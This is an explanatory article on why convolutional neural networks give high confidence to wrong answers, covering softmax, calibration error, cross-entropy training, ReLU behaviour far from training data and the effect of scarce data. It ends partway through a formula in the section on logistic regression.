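# Overconfident false positives in convolutional neural networks: causes, costs and evidence

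## What is an overconfident false positive?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network that slides small learned filters over an image or signal to find patterns, then classifies what it found. People use CNNs to recognise traffic signs, find tumours in scans and detect smoke on hillsides. The network gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. A false positive is a report that something is present when it is not. It is overconfident when its confidence score is higher than the network's accuracy on answers with that score.

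In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, for example, Sandireddy (2026) ran a small detector called YOLOv8n on thousands of photographs and examined its worst mistakes. The detector raised an alarm with a score of 0.80 on an image with neither fire nor smoke. Its highest-scoring false alarms included images of a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom.

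### From pixels to a decision

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three for a colour one. The first layer places a small filter, often three numbers by three, over a patch of the grid, multiplies each filter number by the pixel value beneath it and adds the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image.

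Engineers used to write such filters by hand. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) includes one called the Sobel mask. The mask's left column is 1, 2, 1, its middle column is all zeros, and its right column is −1, −2, −1. Over a patch of even brightness, the products sum to 0. Over a patch whose left column is all 1s and whose other pixels are 0, they sum to 4. The filter therefore detects vertical edges. A CNN does the same arithmetic, but training sets the numbers in its filters.

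*Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Njieutcheu Tassi, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, describes the next steps. The sums from one filter form a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the pattern occurs at each place. An activation function usually sets the negative sums to zero. A pooling layer then shrinks the map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. This reduces an eight-by-eight map to four by four and makes small movements of the object affect the result less. Later layers run their own filters over the maps of earlier layers, which lets the network build complicated patterns out of simple ones. Finally, fully connected layers combine the results into one raw score per class, called a logit.

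Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1 by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

softmax value of class k = exp(logit k) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Suppose a network has three classes, "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road", and an image produces logits of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the softmax values are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network picks "pedestrian", the class with the largest value, and its confidence is 0.936.

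The three values depend only on the differences between the logits, so logits of 105, 102 and 101 would give the same result. If a network has no class for "none of these", the values for the classes it does have must still sum to 1, whatever the picture contains.

### How a detector reports something that is not there

The network above gives one answer for the whole image, while an object detector draws boxes around parts of the image and gives each box a class and a confidence. Most of a typical image is background, so most of the places a detector checks contain no object and should be rejected.

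According to *Focal Loss in 3D Object Detection* (2018), the first stage of a two-stage detector proposes a limited number of candidate locations, and a CNN in the second stage assigns each one to an object class or to the background. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, skip the proposals and score a dense grid of locations in a single pass, so they train on what *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) calls "vast numbers of easy background examples".

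A detector learns to reject background through penalties. *Efficient Brood Cell Detection in Layer Trap Nests for Bees and Wasps* (2026) explains that when YOLO is trained, a prediction in a region without a labelled object counts as a false positive and adds to the error that training is meant to reduce. If the annotators left a real brood cell unmarked, training therefore penalises the network for finding it.

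The detector keeps only the candidates whose confidence passes a threshold. A false positive occurs when a piece of background scores above that threshold for some object class. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, attributes the false positives of modern detectors to this overconfident misclassification of background. In one of the paper's examples, Mask R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector, labelled plates of food "person" with confidences of 77% and 81% in a photograph of a meal converted to greyscale. The paper's images are hand-picked, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

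In Sandireddy's fire test, YOLOv8n raised a false alarm on 2.4% of the images without fire or smoke at a threshold of 0.25. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduced this to 0.7%, but increased the share of real fire and smoke images that it missed from 4.3% to 17.3%. Neither threshold removes the false alarm at 0.80 confidence. Some of the false alarms may be correct detections. In several pictures from hillside cameras, the detector marked a small spot near the horizon, and Sandireddy could not rule out distant smoke that nobody had labelled.

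### False positives, misses and confident errors

The opposite of a false positive is a false negative, or miss, in which the network does not report something that is there. For a yes-or-no question such as "is there a tumour in this scan?", every error is either a false positive or a false negative.

False positives are harder to define for detectors that draw boxes, because a detector can find the right object but place the box slightly wrong. The usual rule, which Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) set out in *TIDE*, a toolbox for sorting detection errors, divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. A detection is correct if this ratio exceeds 0.5 and the class is right, and each real object can match only one detection. All other detections are false positives. A box that covers only a third of a pedestrian is therefore a false positive, even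 though the detector found a real person. Bolya and colleagues call a false positive a "background error" only if its ratio with every real object is 0.1 or less.

The share of false positives that are phantoms (detections of pure background) depends on the task. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that in most cases the detector had correctly registered an object but misplaced or mislabelled it. Adeniji, Obasi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, found nearly the reverse in blood smears from Uganda and Ghana. Of their parasite detector's 1,979 false positives, 1,883 (95%) were pure background, which they attributed mainly to stain debris and other traces of slide preparation. Their detector had only one class, so it could not confuse one class with another, which probably explains part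 of the difference. A published false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these errors it includes.

In Njieutcheu Tassi's dissertation on "overconfident FPs" (submitted in February 2023 and accepted in July 2024), "FP" stands for "false prediction", not "false positive". It covers any wrong answer, such as a phantom obstacle, an overlooked pedestrian or one traffic sign mistaken for another. From here on, "false positive" has only its ordinary, narrower meaning, and "confident error" means any wrong prediction made with high confidence.

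Valdenegro-Toro suggests that with C classes, any wrong prediction with a confidence above 1/C can count as overconfident, but notes that the threshold varies with the task. Taken literally, this rule covers almost every wrong prediction, because the highest of C confidences that sum to 1 is always at least 1/C. With ten classes, a wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.15 would qualify. Njieutcheu Tassi gives 0.5 and above as an example of high confidence. In practice, the threshold that matters is the confidence at which a system acts on a prediction, which differs between systems.

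### Calibration and overconfidence

Overconfidence has to be judged over many predictions, because a single error cannot show it. If a network is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 0.95, that confidence is accurate, even though one in twenty of those predictions is wrong.

A network is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. If only 65 are right, the network is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident.

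The usual summary measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups predictions with similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its share of the predictions.

ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

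Suppose that a network makes 100 predictions, 60 of them at a confidence of 0.95 and 40 at 0.70.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.06, and all of it comes from the confident group. At a confidence of 0.95, the network should have made 3 errors in 60 predictions, but it made 9. The less confident group contains more errors, but its 12 errors in 40 predictions match its confidence of 0.70. Anyone who acts without checking whenever confidence exceeds 0.9 will act on all 9 of the confident group's errors.

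Whether a network counts as overconfident can depend on how its predictions are grouped. Njieutcheu Tassi calls a network overconfident when its average confidence over the whole test set exceeds its accuracy. This definition works in the example, where average confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.79. But if 36 of the 40 less confident predictions had been right instead of 28, accuracy would rise to 0.87, above the average confidence. The network as a whole would then count as slightly underconfident, even though its predictions at 0.95 would be exactly as unreliable as before. The ECE would rise to 0.14, because it uses the absolute gap in each group and so the gaps can't cancel. It doesn't show the direction of either gap, so one still has to look at the groups.

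*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes the best-known of ECE's other limitations. A model that answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 for every picture has an ECE of zero if 70% of the pictures show cats, even though the model is useless. ECE also depends on how one groups the predictions. In Pavlovic's example, nine predictions have an ECE of about 0.10 when split into five groups and about 0.18 when split into ten. Finally, ECE uses only the confidence of the top class. Two networks can give "no creature" the same top score, while one puts most of the remainder on "person" and the other puts most of it on "animal". ECE does not distinguish between these cases, though a self-driving car might need to treat them differently.

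A more basic limitation is that ECE does not distinguish false positives from misses. The nine confident errors in the table could all be false detections of pedestrians or all be missed pedestrians, and the ECE would be 0.06 either way.

Nor do many false positives imply overconfidence. In the malaria study, Adeniji and colleagues kept every detection with a confidence of at least 0.10, and only 51% of the parasite detector's reports were right. Yet its correct detections had an average confidence of 0.448 and its false positives 0.258, which puts the average over all its reports at about 0.36, well below 51%. The detector was wrong about half the time and still underconfident. The very low cut-off explains much of this, as it lets in a crowd of weak detections that most users would discard. (The detector, a YOLOv12 model, also uses attention, a mechanism for relating distant parts of an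 image, so it is not a pure CNN.)

### Ordinary, shifted and out-of-distribution inputs

Measurements of accuracy and calibration hold for inputs like those in the test set. Three kinds of input need separate treatment.

Ordinary inputs are new photographs of the same kinds of object as in the training data, taken in much the same way. Under distribution shift, the classes stay the same but the conditions change, for example when a hospital buys another scanner, fog sets in, or the images come from a population that the training data did not include. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the classes the network learned.

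A shift in the input data can multiply false positives without any change to the network. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), a study of detectors that find people in drone images, set confidence thresholds at one location to allow a chosen number of false detections, then applied them at new locations. There the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times the target number, because more of the unfamiliar background scored above the threshold. With a threshold meant to allow one false detection per frame, it produced up to 3.08.

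A network that can choose only from its known classes cannot classify an out-of-distribution (OOD) input correctly. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, show a detector whose classes include "horse" but not "giraffe". Given a giraffe, it drew a box around the animal and labelled it a horse with a confidence of 0.96. Whether that is a harmful false positive depends on how the detector is used. A survey of wild horses would count a horse that isn't there, but a car that has to brake for large animals would still correctly brake.

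"Robustness" normally means how well a network keeps its accuracy on corrupted, shifted or deliberately altered inputs. Accuracy can't be measured this way for the giraffe, because none of the available classes is correct. The best the network can do is report low confidence or report nothing. Njieutcheu Tassi's definition covers such cases by saying that a network lacks robustness if it makes a false prediction on an unsuitable input instead of withholding a prediction or requesting human help. A network can keep its accuracy despite blur and noise and still lack robustness under this definition.

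### The claim to be tested

Njieutcheu Tassi's dissertation opens by arguing that CNNs overfit, learning the noise in their training data or memorising the examples, because the network is very large or the data are scarce. Overfitting leads to errors on new data and inflates the network's confidence in them. CNNs also lack robustness, so they give wrong answers to shifted and OOD inputs when they should give none. When a CNN's output controls a machine or settles a decision, these confident errors lead to wrong actions, such as collisions in robotics, wrong treatments in medicine and higher costs in finance.

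Each link in this chain needs its own evidence, though the chain is plausible and common in introductions to technical work. The dissertation cites earlier research for the links about overfitting and robustness, and illustrates the harms with imagined cases. Its own experiments test a method for telling right predictions from wrong ones on four image datasets, and do not measure collisions, treatments or losses.

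Even the link between overfitting and overconfidence is imprecise, because the dissertation defines overfitting in two ways. Under the stricter definition, a network overfits if some other network would do worse on the training data but better on the test data. Under the looser one, it overfits whenever its test error exceeds its training error, which is true of nearly every network in use. Overfitting in the looser sense is too common to explain why some networks are more overconfident than others, so a test of the link has to compare degrees of overfitting.

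The hypothetical harms also include both false positives and misses. In the robotics example, a self-driving car fails to register a pedestrian, which is a miss. Valdenegro-Toro instead mentions false positives, which could stop a vehicle suddenly or switch off its autonomous mode. The medical example includes both errors. A network that overlooks diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, keeps a patient from treatment, and one that reports it wrongly exposes a healthy patient to cost, discomfort and risk. In the financial example, a bank's model gives a good score to a client who cannot repay. This is a false positive if the model is meant to identify sound borrowers and a miss if it is meant to identify likely defaulters.

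Overconfidence makes an error more harmful only if the system uses the confidence score. Guo and colleagues describe how a careful system would use it. A car would rely more on its other sensors when its network had low confidence about an obstacle, and a diagnostic system would refer low-confidence cases to a doctor. A low-confidence error would trigger these fallbacks, but a high-confidence error would not. If the system acts on the top class and ignores the score, an error at 0.55 does the same damage as an error at 0.99.

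## Why does a CNN give high confidence to wrong answers?

A confidence near 1 requires only a large enough gap between logits. With two classes, confidence is 0.99 when the higher logit exceeds the other by 4.6, and 0.9999 when it exceeds it by 9.2. Many image classifiers produce much larger gaps. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on stopping outsiders from copying a classifier, measured the gap between the two highest logits on several benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the median gap was 14.4, which leaves the other nine classes a combined confidence of less than 0.00001. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the median was 5.5, but one image in ten had a gap of 15 or more.

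Such gaps are harmless when the answer is right, but they also occur when it is wrong. This happens partly because of how training enlarges the logits, how softmax treats an image that fits no class, and how the logits behave far from the training data.

### Training goes on after the answers are right

Engineers usually train a classifier by minimising the cross-entropy loss, also called the negative log-likelihood. For a single image, the loss is the negative logarithm of the softmax value that the network gives to the correct class.

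loss = −log(softmax value of the correct class)

In the earlier street scene, the logits for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road" were 5, 2 and 1. If the image does show a pedestrian, the correct class has a softmax value of 0.936 and the loss is 0.066. The network's top class is already correct, but doubling all three logits would cut the loss to 0.003, and no finite logits would bring it to zero. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers in its filters and fully connected layers) to lower the loss. Training therefore keeps enlarging the logits even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

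Now suppose a new image produces the same logits but shows a cyclist. The loss is 3.07. Doubling the logits raises the loss to 6.00 and the confidence in the wrong answer from 0.936 to 0.997. Accuracy stays the same because doubling the logits does not change which one is largest.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights of linear classifiers, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of the inputs, never stop growing during training. They assumed separable data, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Scaling up those weights always lowers the training loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Under gradient descent, the size of the weights grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Their direction settles on the boundary with the widest margin between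 the classes, which often helps accuracy. But if even one held-out image falls on the wrong side of that boundary, the average held-out loss also grows logarithmically.

Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 for far longer than usual. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and the weight norm measures the overall size of the last layer's weights.

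| Epoch | Weight norm | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Between epoch 50 and the end of training, the network's validation error fell while its validation loss more than doubled. Soudry and colleagues consider the rising loss harmless because the model classifies no worse, and they advise using the error rate instead to decide when to stop training. This is sensible advice for anyone who uses only the predicted class, but the rising loss is a warning for a system that acts on the confidence score.

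A CNN is not a linear classifier, so the proof does not cover it directly. Lyu and Li, in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), extended the margin result to networks in which scaling all the weights by a constant scales the logits by a power of that constant. According to *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021), these include CNNs that use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, and have no bias terms (constants added to a layer's sums). *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extended the result to networks with residual connections, the shortcuts between layers found in most modern CNNs, for a loss closely related to cross-entropy. These results all describe training that continues indefinitely. Engineers stop after a set number of epochs and often penalise large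 weights, so real logits stay finite.

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that larger logits do not always make calibration worse. If nearly all the confident answers are right, pushing their confidence towards 1 is harmless. It worsens calibration when the predictions are already overconfident and their accuracy does not improve. In the earlier example, 51 of 60 predictions at a confidence of 0.95 were right. If further training moves all 60 to 0.99 and the same 51 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.10 to 0.14.

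### What Guo and colleagues found in 2017

A 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues later reported that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer CNN design from 1998, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a 110-layer ResNet (a CNN with residual connections) had an ECE of 16.53%. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where their ECEs were 3.02% and 4.6%.

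They then varied one design choice at a time. ECE rose when they added layers to a ResNet and when they added filters to each layer. It also rose in a six-layer CNN when they used batch normalisation, which standardises the values passing between layers, although accuracy improved slightly. They offered no firm explanation for that result. In the 110-layer ResNet, ECE kept falling as they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. However, the top 2015 models on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, used a tenth or less of the weight decay of earlier ones.

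Guo and colleagues stated that they could not claim causality, and changing the number of layers also changes many other things. The weight-decay result is the easiest to connect to a mechanism, because the penalty directly limits the weight growth that cross-entropy encourages. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) also found that networks with large weights tended to be less well calibrated.

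The training curves in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" support the claim that overfitting inflates confidence. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss was rising. The network was overfitting its probabilities while its choice of class was still improving, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have missed the overfitting.

### The rising loss comes from the mistakes

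Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tracked the test images it got right separately from those it got wrong. After epoch 150, when they cut the size of each weight adjustment tenfold, the average test loss and ECE began to rise together. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The softmax values became more concentrated on a single class in both groups, which means the network was becoming steadily more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

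To test whether growing weights caused the overconfidence, Mukhoti and colleagues trained the same network with focal loss, which reduces the penalty on images that the network already classifies confidently, so training does less to enlarge their logits. The last-layer weights were at first larger than under cross-entropy, but became smaller between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated. The loss on misclassified test images rose much less under focal loss. This is better evidence than a correlation across architectures because only the loss function changed, though the detailed analysis covers one architecture on one dataset. Stopping the cross-entropy network early also lowered its ECE, but left it with a significantly higher error rate.

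*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that, in the networks it compared, cross-entropy training produced logits about 15 times as large overall as squared-error training did. However, squared error tends to leave a classifier underconfident.

### Medium-sized networks can be the worst

Guo and colleagues' finding that bigger networks are more overconfident does not always hold. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained 90 small CNNs on CIFAR-100, with two designs, 18 sizes and five random starting points per size. Within each design, they varied the width but not the number of layers. In the plainer design, overconfidence rose with size and then fell.

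| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 41.7% | 0.013 |
| 175,000 | 62.9% | 0.059 |
| 680,000 | 70.1% | 0.098 |
| 1.2 million | 71.8% | 0.110 |
| 2.7 million | 73.8% | 0.102 |
| 4.7 million | 75.3% | 0.082 |

The network with 1.2 million parameters had a mean confidence of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.718. The difference, about 0.11, is almost the same as its expected calibration error (ECE). The two values are this close when nearly every group of predictions is overconfident.

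In the other design, MobileNetV2, ECE rose with each increase in size, from 0.016 at 214,000 parameters to 0.072 at 19.8 million. The last increase more than doubled the number of parameters. It made the network more confident but barely more accurate, with ECE rising from 0.059 to 0.072 and accuracy from 70.0% to 70.2%.

The fall in overconfidence among the larger plain networks is evidence against a simple link between overfitting and overconfidence. Training loss kept falling as these networks grew, and the largest fitted its training images almost perfectly but misclassified a quarter of the test images. Yet it was less overconfident than the network a quarter of its size. The study used only one dataset and varied only network width, so it is unclear whether overconfidence would peak near 1.2 million parameters on another task, or peak at all.

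The smallest plain network has an excellent ECE of 0.013, although it is wrong on 58% of the test images. Its ECE is low because its confidence is also low, averaging 0.425, close to its accuracy of 41.7%. Its confidence scores are somewhat informative, averaging 0.57 on correct answers and 0.32 on wrong ones. Gaps between confidence and accuracy in different groups can't cancel in the ECE, so the average gap across the 15 groups was small. Alnemari and colleagues therefore go a little too far in calling the low ECE mainly a match between mean confidence and overall accuracy, which need not hold at each level of confidence.

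A low ECE can hide a small group of badly calibrated predictions. Suppose that 2% of a network's predictions have a confidence of about 0.95 and a third of these are wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy in that group is 0.28, but it adds less than 0.006 to the ECE. These are the predictions that would trigger an automatic alarm. A small network whose confidence is rarely high could have an ECE of 0.013 and still be unreliable whenever its confidence is high.

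### The choice of optimiser matters too

Two networks of the same size, trained on the same images, can differ in calibration because they were trained with different optimisers, the rules that turn the loss into weight adjustments. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked ECE throughout training with five optimisers and compared it with sharpness, the curvature of the loss around the current weights in the direction where it is greatest. Most of this work used a small network without convolutions, because measuring sharpness takes a lot of computation.

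On the training images, ECE and sharpness rose together, peaked at about the same time and then declined. Their average correlation ranged from 0.63 for the optimiser Muon to 0.92 for SAM, which is designed to find flat regions of the loss. On test images, the correlation was 0.96 or higher for plain gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and SAM, but only 0.15 for the widely used AdamW and −0.10 for Muon. With Muon, ECE fell almost to zero on the training images but stayed high on the test images.

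Morosini and colleagues explain the difference in calibration between training and test images using the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, all the training margins are positive, and further training widens them. Confidence on these images then approaches 1, which matches their accuracy, so the expected calibration error (ECE) on the training set shrinks towards zero. A misclassified test image has a negative margin, and nothing in the training pushes it up. Continued growth in the logits can therefore worsen calibration on new images even as it improves calibration on the training set.

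They also proved that with K classes, ECE is at most K − 1 times the average of exp(−margin), where each margin is the smallest at any point close to the image. On a perfectly classified training set there is also a matching lower bound, so the margins determine ECE up to a constant. On test data the upper bound is usually too high to be informative, because ECE can never exceed 1 and every misclassified image has an exp(−margin) above 1. For a ten-class network with a 20% error rate, the bound is above 1.8.

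In a separate experiment, a 20-layer ResNet (a type of CNN) trained on CIFAR-10 had a test ECE of 0.081 with stochastic gradient descent, 0.065 with Muon, 0.061 with AdamW and 0.020 with SAM. The SAM network was also the most accurate, at 85.0% against 75.2% to 80.7% for the others, which may partly explain its lower ECE. The result is also hard to reconcile with the smaller network, where SAM reduced sharpness but reached about the same peak ECE on the training images as ordinary gradient descent. The choice of optimiser affects overconfidence, but sharpness does not yet reliably predict how much.

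### Softmax has no answer for "none of these"

The fixed total of 1 also affects the network's output for images that don't belong to exactly one of its classes. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives two examples, using a network whose only classes are cat and dog. Given a picture with one of each, the network may return 0.5 and 0.5, which looks like indecision even if it has detected both animals clearly. Given a picture of a cactus, it must still classify the image as a cat or a dog.

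High confidence requires one logit to be well above the rest, not just a fixed total. With the same total, the cactus could also get 0.5 and 0.5, and with 1,000 classes the top score could be as low as 0.001. But since only the differences between logits count, the top logit need not be high in itself. Softmax gives the first class 0.991 for logits of 10, 5 and 4, and also for −1, −6 and −7, which are low for all three classes.

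Bendale and Boult (2015) observed in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that a class can gain confidence without any increase in its own logit when the logits of the other classes fall. They suggested that this happens in many "fooling images", synthetic pictures that look meaningless to people but receive high-confidence labels. In their experience, only a small fraction of unknown inputs got a low value for every class, which would allow a threshold to reject them.

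An alternative is to give each class its own sigmoid output, a value between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the other classes. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses this approach to identify types of radio signal, arguing that forcing the values to sum to 1 makes sense only if the list of classes is complete. For logits of −1, −6 and −7, the sigmoid values are 0.27, 0.002 and 0.001, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject the input. For 10, 5 and 4, all three exceed 0.98. (A network trained with sigmoid outputs would learn different logits, so the example shows only the arithmetic.)

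Another option is to add a class for "none of these", which can help. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks with an extra "unknown" output on real examples from outside the known classes, then tested them on other unfamiliar classes. This simple method did consistently better than more elaborate ones on difficult benchmarks built from ImageNet. Some of the other methods had done well on small benchmarks but failed on these, where the unknown classes looked much like the known ones. However, Bendale and Boult object that nobody can collect training examples of everything a network might meet. Two-stage detectors already have a "none of these" class, for background, and one of them still labelled plates of food as people.

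### Far from the training data, ReLU networks become certain

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of networks will inevitably give high confidence to some meaningless inputs. The family includes CNNs with ReLU activations, residual connections, and max or average pooling.

The proof depends on the shape of the function such a network computes. A ReLU either passes a value on unchanged or replaces it with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, each logit is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. When a unit switches, this function changes. The network thus divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and each logit follows a single affine function within each region.

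The function f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 1) is a simple example with one input. It is 0 for negative x, rises with a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, and falls with a slope of −1 beyond 1. The two outer regions of these three extend to infinity, and the slope stays constant throughout each.

Multiplying an input x by an ever larger factor α moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The theorem shows that for almost every x, the confidence at αx approaches 1 as α grows, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates it. If one did, the theorem would fail only for inputs in the region where the slopes are identical.

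The proof relies on each region being convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region therefore cannot return to it, and since the number of regions is finite, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. One class has the highest rate, except in a negligible set of directions where two classes tie. The gap between its logit and each of the others grows linearly with α, so the softmax confidence for that class approaches 1.

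Suppose an input in this last region has logits of 2, 1 and 0, and ignore the constant terms, which matter less as α grows.

| Factor α | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 |

A CNN can become more confident in a class as an input moves further from everything in the training set, even though the input looks no more like that class. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, does not prevent this, because the network still reaches the same confidence further from the training data.

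Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, an older design that compares the input with stored training examples. Each example contributes to the logits according to its distance from the input:

logit of class k = sum over training examples of (weight for class k) × exp(−γ × distance²)

Far from all the training examples, every term approaches zero. The logits become nearly equal, so the softmax gives each of the K classes a value near 1/K, as it should for an unfamiliar input. The second theorem of Hein and colleagues guarantees that every value is within ε of 1/K if the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε)), where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 guarantees that all ten values lie between 0.09 and 0.11. Hein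 and colleagues call finding a comparable guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

The researchers acknowledge a practical limit to their result for ReLU networks. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually 0 and 1, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. To see whether the effect matters within that range, they generated random noise and scaled it up until the network reported 99.9% confidence. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was 8.1. They then moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, and 99.9% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. For networks trained on three other datasets, the share was between 98.7% and 99.9%. Even networks trained to give low confidence on noise reached 99.9% confidence when the inputs were scaled far enough.

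These images are unusual, and the scaling selected them for high confidence. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in uniform noise exceed the maximum, so most of the image ends up at full brightness. Confidence was lower on noise that Hein and colleagues had smoothed but not scaled in this way. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on this noise was 0.825, compared with 0.949 on real test images, and the mean for a network trained on handwritten digits was only 0.463.

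Unfamiliar photographs may not be "far away" in the theorem's sense. The theorem concerns inputs that produce ever larger values in a network's later layers. Inputs from unknown classes tend to produce smaller values there than familiar ones do, according to earlier work cited by van den Bergh and colleagues. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), by Pearce and colleagues, examined when softmax confidence works as a sign of unfamiliarity. According to a summary in *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), they concluded that extrapolation was a less important cause of failure than overlap in the final layer, where an unfamiliar input produces nearly the same features as a familiar one. Overlap is the more natural explanation for the giraffe labelled "horse", since the two animals share much of their shape.

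## Does scarce training data make confident errors worse?

Njieutcheu Tassi treats scarce data as a cause of overfitting, and therefore of overconfidence. This implies both that a network makes more errors when it learns from fewer images and that its confidence does not fall enough to match. Suppose that a smaller training set lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%. If average confidence also falls, from 0.92 to 0.72, the network is no more overconfident than before, and a system that refers doubtful cases to a person will refer more of them. If confidence falls only to 0.88, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 2 to 18 percentage points, and the system will fail to refer many of the extra errors.

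More training data doesn't always improve accuracy. In *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets*, Sgarro, Mendikowski and colleagues (2026) trained 39 small CNN designs on 5% to 100% of the training images in four medical datasets, for a total of 5,460 runs. Some designs were more than 2 percentage points less accurate with the whole training set than with part of it, and the researchers call the last 20% of the data "potentially counterproductive". This probably overstates the problem, because they compared each design's final accuracy with its best average at any of seven sizes, and with only five runs per size some drops will occur by chance. They recorded only accuracy, so their results don't show whether scarce data makes errors more confident.

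### Overconfidence without memorisation

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression, a much simpler classifier than a CNN, is overconfident even when it has far more training examples than weights and so cannot memorise them. Logistic regression has one weight per input value. It multiplies each input value by its weight, adds the products to get a score, and converts the score into the probability of class 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(score) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score)).

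Their theorem assumes nearly ideal conditions. The labels really do come from a logistic model, so the classifier has the right form. The input values are independent and Gaussian (they follow a bell curve), and training minimises cross-entropy without any penalty on large weights. Let d be the number of weights and n the number of examples, and let both grow while d/n stays fixed at a small value. For every predicted probability p between 0.5 and 1, the theorem then gives:

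p − actual frequency of class 1 ≈ C × d/n

C is a positive number that depends on p and the size of the true weights. Doubling the number of examples therefore roughly halves the overconfidence.

The overconfidence arises because the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the training labels, which gives them a slightly wrong size and direction. Among all the inputs that receive a score s, and so a predicted probability σ(s), the actual frequency of class 1 is:

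actual frequency = average of σ(r × cos θ × s + sin θ × L × Z)

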